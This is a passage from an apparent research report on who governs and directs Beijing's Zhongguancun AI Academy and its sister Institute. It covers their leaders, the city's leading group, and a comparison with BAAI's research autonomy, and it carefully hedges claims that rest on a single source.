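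| Supervising authority | Not found | Science and Technology Commission, according to labindex only |
| Council | No members found | Liu Tieyan as chairman, according to labindex only; no other members found |
| Party organisation | No committee or secretary found | No committee or secretary found |
| Executive leadership | Liu Tieyan, president (July 2026); Dong Bin, executive vice-president (June 2026) | Shao Bin, president (undated) |

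Anything described as "not found" may still exist. For example, both institutions almost certainly have a Party organisation, because Party rules require one wherever there are three or more full members. Its power is harder to guess without knowing each institution's legal form.

Xinhua called the Academy a "higher education research institution", Deep News called it "a new type of institution", and labindex lists it under "nonprofit". None of these is a registered legal form. The Academy may not legally be a university, since its students stay enrolled elsewhere.

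The Ministry of Education and the city founded the Academy together, so either could be responsible for it now. The best clue would be a notice of Liu's appointment as president, because it would show which level of government made the choice, but none has come to light. Both levels appoint university leaders in Beijing. In November 2026 the ministry's Party group announced a new president for Beijing University of Chemical Technology, according to the Communist Party's news site. A month earlier, the organisation department of the city's Party committee had announced one for Beijing International Studies University, as Beijing Daily's website reported. In the summer of 2026 the city committee also chose a vice-president and a deputy Party secretary for Beijing Information Science and Technology University, according to a report on Sina.

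Labindex lists the Science and Technology Commission as the Institute's parent body and 28 October 2024 as its founding date. The Commission is a plausible parent because it is responsible for new-type R&D institutions, but this still needs confirmation from an official record. No source found lists Haidian as the supervising authority of either institution.

It is also unknown whether the city, Haidian, a ministry, a university or a company has a seat on either council. Beijing Youth Daily described the 31 partner universities as "co-building" the Academy (共建高校), which might entitle them to a say in running it, but the newspaper mentioned no seats. Officials' appearances at the Academy do not establish that they have seats either. For example, the mayor's requests during the July 2026 visit were instructions to the mayor's own subordinates, which did not require a council seat.

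Wenzhou-Kean University, a Chinese-American university in eastern China, publishes the kind of information that is missing here. According to its *Board of Directors*, the board is the university's highest authority and has 15 voting directors. Wenzhou's city government appoints eight and the trustees of Kean University in the United States appoint seven, so the city's appointees have a majority if they vote together. But universities of this type come under special regulations for Chinese-foreign cooperation, and the Academy and the Institute need not have anything similar.

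### The leaders

Liu Tieyan was the Academy's president in July 2026, according to *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (Beijing Daily, 北京日报, 2026). Dong Bin was its executive vice-president in June 2026, according to both Beijing Youth Daily and Du and colleagues.

Only labindex lists Liu as chair of the Institute as well, so that remains unconfirmed. The evidence that Shao Bin heads the Institute is better. *Bin Shao*, an undated copy of Shao's home page, also lists Shao as the Institute's president and as a full professor at the Academy.

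If labindex is right about Liu, the president of the Academy also chairs the council or board of directors that oversees Shao at the Institute. The two institutions could then coordinate closely through Liu, whatever their legal relationship. But Liu might not be able to commit both institutions alone, because a president often needs approval for major decisions and a chair may have only one vote.

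Liu and Shao both came from Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Tie-Yan Liu*, Liu worked for about two decades at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing, co-founded its AI for Science laboratory in 2022, and later led the Asian team. Shao was a senior research manager in the same laboratory and started its groups for computational biology and scientific computing.

Five of the eight senior people whom labindex lists across the two institutions used to work at Microsoft Research. They include Qin Tao, a vice-president of the Academy, and Zheng Shuxin, a deputy director of the Institute who leads its work on large models. The remaining three of the eight are Dong, from Peking University, and two more vice-presidents of the Academy, Li Guoliang from Tsinghua University and Liu Chenglin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

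All eight are researchers, and labindex lists no government career for any of them. This is only weak evidence that officials stay out of management, because a directory of AI laboratories could easily leave out a Party secretary or an administrator with no publications.

### The city's leading group

The city Party committee's leading group on education, technology and talent covers the Academy's field but is not the Academy's board. The group's office is in the Science and Technology Commission, which may supervise the Institute.

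Leading groups coordinate departments that would otherwise act separately. Beijing Youth Daily reported that this one, which the city set up in March 2025, had studied and promoted 36 major matters by June 2026. They included introducing 48 subjects at Beijing's universities, some because the city urgently needed graduates in them and others because they might become important later. The group also worked on recruiting leading scientists on individually tailored terms, on a zone where young people could start businesses, and on helping universities commercialise research.

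The newspaper's examples are all policies for the whole city, whereas a council would decide matters inside one institution, such as the Academy's annual budget or who should be its president. The Academy had also been teaching students for about six months before the group existed, so someone else must have been making its main decisions then. And since the Ministry of Education co-founded the Academy, a board would probably have to give the ministry a say, which a committee of the city's Party organisation does not need to do.

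The group can still influence the Academy a great deal. City departments would treat its call for a "National AI Academy", which probably meant the Zhongguancun Academy, as a priority. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the Commission's duties include carrying out the city Party committee's decisions, so it might respond with research money, while other departments might offer premises or housing. The Academy's leaders would have good reason to cooperate, but they or whoever supervises them would still have to turn the call into a budget, a timetable and projects.

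The Commission's two roles could make particular decisions hard to trace. If it told the Institute to start a project, an outsider would need to see the document to know whether the Commission was acting as the leading group's office or as the Institute's supervising authority.

### Public backing and public direction

As a new-type R&D institution, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, can choose its own research tasks and decide how to spend its research money, according to Beijing Daily. This is some evidence that a publicly backed AI institute in Beijing can direct its own research.

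For example, the newspaper reported that a project to build very large AI models began in October 2020 with more than 100 researchers from ten universities, institutes and companies. They decided from the start to release the results openly, which was not yet common for large models. City officials thought the technology had great potential and approved extra money for BAAI to buy computing power. Eight months into the project, the team released WuDao 2.0, a model on the scale of a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

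BAAI was free to spend its budget, but the city decided whether the project would get the extra money for computing. An institute in that position can pick its own topics and still have good reason to pick ones that officials will want to expand. Beijing Daily did not report how much the city paid, who first asked for the money or what conditions came with it.

The account is also friendly. Beijing Daily is the newspaper of the city's Party committee, and the account relies mainly on Huang Tiejun, who chairs BAAI's council and called the funding decision invaluable. Huang is a professor at Peking University. Tsinghua AIR's *Visiting Professor* describes an earlier chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, as a computer scientist and former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft. Neither was a career official, but their backgrounds don't show who chose them or who else sat on the council.

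Tsinghua AIR, a research institute at Tsinghua University, describes BAAI as non-profit, while The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, calls it "state-run". Both descriptions can be right if "state-run" means that the state founded and funds BAAI, but the term conflicts with Beijing Daily's account if it means that officials choose the research.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, places more weight on direction from above. Johnson argues that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) has become a top priority in the Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. Success would also tie such models to the Party-state's system of governance, which would cover how developers align and export them. Johnson's examples include the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020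 with backing from the city and the national science ministry.

If Johnson is right, officials would have little need to choose individual projects, because they could set the priorities, fund institutes that share them and let researchers work freely within those limits. BAAI's large-model project fits this description about as well as Beijing Daily's story of independence. A project that BAAI wanted and officials did not would be a better test, but no such case has come to light.

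BAAI's experience shows that an institute in Beijing can receive public backing and keep considerable control over its research. This is also the city's stated policy. In its 2026 budget document, the Commission promises to reduce micromanagement and give research bodies more say over their work. The Institute resembles BAAI more closely than the Academy does, especially if the Commission supervises it, because the Commission also helped launch BAAI.

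The Academy is harder to compare because the Ministry of Education co-founded it and its main purpose is doctoral training. The ministry controls how many doctoral students universities may admit, so it could limit the Academy's growth through the partner universities without interfering in research projects.

Neither institution is known to have BAAI's freedom over tasks and spending. The Academy lets students propose projects, but these are a small minority. The others could have come from supervisors, the Academy's leaders, companies or government programmes. Beijing Youth Daily called all of the Academy's projects "organised" research (有组织的科研), a policy term for work that institutions plan around set goals. Some students work on "national strategic tasks", but it is not known how many such projects there are or who selects them.
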